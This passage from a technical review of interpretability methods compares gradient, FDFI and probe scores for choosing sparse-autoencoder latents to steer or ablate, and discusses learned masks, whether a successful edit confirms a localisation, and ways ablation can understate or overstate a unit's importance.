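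The gradient estimate is less accurate for larger steps. When the team steered the FDFI latents by the largest activation observed for each latent, the estimate was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of latents, depending on the model. At five times that activation, it was off by more than half for 65% to 74%, though it was still closer than the probe coefficient for at least 95%. Mueller and colleagues set latents to five times their highest activation in the steering experiment described earlier, so researchers do use interventions of about this strength.

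### Choosing which latents to change

A score can estimate effect sizes poorly and still rank the latents correctly. Guo and colleagues tested this on 28 model-task pairs by checking whether the latent that a score ranked first had the largest steering effect per unit of change. Choosing latents at random would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28 pairs.

| Steering step | FDFI | Probe coefficient | Gradient |
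|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| Largest observed activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Twice the largest activation | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Five times the largest activation | 2 | 3 | 5 |

FDFI and the probe coefficient did no better than chance at any of these steps. The candidates had already been selected using FDFI, so this result shows only that FDFI did not rank them well. The gradient's advantage had mostly disappeared by the largest step.

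The gradient and the steering effects in this comparison came from the same prompts. For a stricter test, the team selected sets of up to ten latents on some prompts and ablated them on others. Ablating the sets chosen by gradient changed the answer's log probability more than ablating sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations. It also had a larger effect than ablating sets chosen by differences in average activation in 24 of the 28.

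Against FDFI, the gradient sets had the larger effect in 23 of the 28, but on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger average effect, by 0.21 standard deviations of the log probability. The confidence interval for the overall difference, which allows for the choice of tasks, includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that gradients select better than FDFI. The design also favours gradients, because the gradient rule searches for the set with the largest predicted effect and the test then measures that effect. Users also don't always want an intervention to have a large effect on the answer.

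In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) had already separated latents by what activates them and what they do. They used the logit lens, which converts a latent's direction into a list of words that the latent should promote. To compute a latent's input score, they take the words that activate it most strongly and calculate what share of them are also among its top 20 logit-lens words. To compute its output score, they strongly increase the latent's activation while the model processes a neutral phrase, then measure the probability the model assigns to the best-ranked of those 20 words.

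Few latents had high values of both scores. In Gemma-2's early layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reversed in the late layers. One early latent fired on the word "primary". Raising its activation moderately had no useful effect, and raising it further made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing a text that had just mentioned a primary school. Raising a late latent with an input score of zero made the model write fluently about hair.

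The team then kept only latents with high output scores and found that the steered texts contained more of the latents' logit-lens words. This is weak evidence, because the output score rewards latents for promoting the same words. AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades the steered text, is a more independent test:

| Method, on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
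| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over AxBench's figures. Compared with their own run without the filter, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The benchmark pairs each concept with one latent, so the filter also seems to drop the concepts whose latents fail it, which would leave an easier set. The result supports choosing latents by their effects, but less strongly than a two- to threefold gain would.

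*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ranking latents by activation × gradient with ranking them by activation alone. The test used questions about short passages that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly. Zeroing the ten latents with the highest average activation left 92% of the answers exactly right, whereas zeroing the ten with the highest activation × gradient left 51%. Zeroing the latents ranked lowest by either score had almost no effect.

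The same latents were much less useful for steering. The team replaced a question's top latents with those from another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the other question instead. With ten latents, it did so 8.0% of the time when they were chosen by activation × gradient and 4.6% when they were chosen by activation alone. Using more latents lowered both figures. A latent may be necessary for an answer even if inserting it elsewhere rarely produces that answer.

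Activation-based scores can still narrow the search. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the highest statistical scores is not the best way to choose latents for steering. Latents with directions similar to that of a probe for the target behaviour tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that some useful latents are fragments of a concept that the SAE has split.

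### Gradients and learned masks

A gradient estimates the effect of each unit separately, at the model's current state. Training a mask, as in the MIB experiments, instead uses the effects of changing many units together. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on another part of MIB, where the task is to find the components a model needs for a certain kind of question, rather than those that hold a particular variable.

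Their method gives every component a score, initially zero. Each training step picks a random number k, mostly preserves the k highest-scoring components, and moves the others towards the values they have on an input that calls for a different answer. Training then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because k keeps changing, training produces one ranking that works for both small and large sets, whereas earlier methods needed a separate mask for each size.

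Arora and colleagues prove that the method's first training step computes a version of input × gradient, and that the average first step corresponds to integrated gradients, apart from a constant shift. Further training can correct errors in these initial scores because it accounts for the effects of changing components together.

On the benchmark's leaderboard, the trained ranking scored 5.6 on average and the runner-up scored 1.95. The score is the model's preference for the right answer when only the top-ranked components keep their values, divided by its original preference and averaged over component sets of different sizes. Arora and colleagues point out that this ratio can be far above 1, so a set that exaggerates the preference can offset one that loses it, and that large sets dominate the average.

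They therefore added a measure that gives small sets more weight and depends only on whether the right answer still ranks first. On this measure, integrated gradients scored almost as well as the learned ranking, and better for some kinds of component. The learned ranking scored higher than integrated gradients when the team trained it more often on small sets. The advantage of learned masks over gradients is therefore much less clear if the goal is a short list of units.

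Weaker gradient methods largely agreed with the learned ranking about attention heads, the components that move information between words, but not about which MLP blocks mattered. Direct interventions on single components agreed more closely with the learned ranking, which suggests that the weaker gradient methods were wrong where the two differed.

### Does a successful edit confirm a location?

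To support a claim that certain units hold a fact, researchers often edit those units and check that the model's answer changes accordingly. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) lists many studies that validated their conclusions this way, but points out that a successful edit does not show whether components with higher localisation scores are easier to edit, whether the same change is possible without touching the edited component, or whether another component would be a better place for the edit.

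The paper tests whether the layer where a fact is localised is also the best place to edit it, and shows that editing can work better in other layers. The localisation could still be correct, because tracing measures which activations carry the fact in the unedited model, whereas an edit adds a new computation that can override the old one from a different layer.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) searches for the best possible edit at attention heads selected by a localisation method, then does the same at randomly chosen heads. Editing the random heads often worked just as well, so a successful edit at the selected heads was not evidence that they were special.

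To see why this can happen, suppose the output is y = z₁ + 0.01z₂, where z₁ carries the variable, z₂ is noise, and both have variance one. Adding 1 to z₁ raises the output by 1, and so does adding 100 to z₂. If we judge an edit only by whether it produces the desired output, the two units look equally good. A fair comparison has to limit the size of the edits or try the same search on other units, just as a learned direction has to be compared with the whole state.

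### When ablation misleads

Ablation requires no search for a good edit, but it can understate a unit's importance when other units carry the same information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that this affected the dispute over selectivity. A follow-up study confirmed that ablating selective units one at a time did no special damage, but ablating several together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

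The rest of the network can also compensate for the missing unit. Suppose a unit has the value z = 1.2, a backup unit computes max(0, 1 − z), and the output is their sum. The backup is 0 at first, so the output is 1.2. If we zero the unit, the backup rises to 1 and the output falls only to 1. The ablation suggests that the unit contributes 0.2, although it supplied the entire output before the ablation. The gradient doesn't account for the backup, so it predicts a fall of 1.2. Both numbers are correct, but the gradient measures how much the output depends on the unit now, while the ablation measures how much the output changes after the backup compensates.

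Leavitt and Morcos point out that an ablation can also reduce accuracy on one class and raise it on others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. They add that the class that gets worse is not always the one the unit was selective for. Researchers should therefore measure the specific outputs that the localisation claim is about.

Ablation can overstate a unit's importance if it sets the unit to a value that the network never encounters. Suppose a unit z equals 5 + 0.1x, where x is a standardised variable, and a later layer recovers x by computing 10(z − 5). Setting z to its average of 5 makes the output 0, which only removes x. Setting z to 0 makes the output −50, far outside its usual range. Zeroing would have the same effect on a unit that was always exactly 5, even though that unit would carry no information. PolarBERT's latent 973 may be an example, since both lowering and raising it did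 damage.

Zero is a normal value for an SAE latent. The average is often less typical, because it makes the latent slightly active on inputs where it is usually inactive. But setting one latent to a normal value can still create an abnormal combination. In the model with H = (X, X), zeroing the first activation gives (0, X), which never occurs unless X is zero. Guo and colleagues' ablations also fell almost entirely outside the variation they observed, though they again measured that variation within very small groups of prompts.

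Shifting a unit towards a value that it takes on other inputs usually disturbs the network less than removing the unit, and sometimes detects effects that removal misses. Antverg and Belinkov changed the gender of many predicted words by shifting 50 units whose removal had almost no effect. Copying values from another input keeps each unit within its natural range, but copying only some of the units can still combine values that never occur together.
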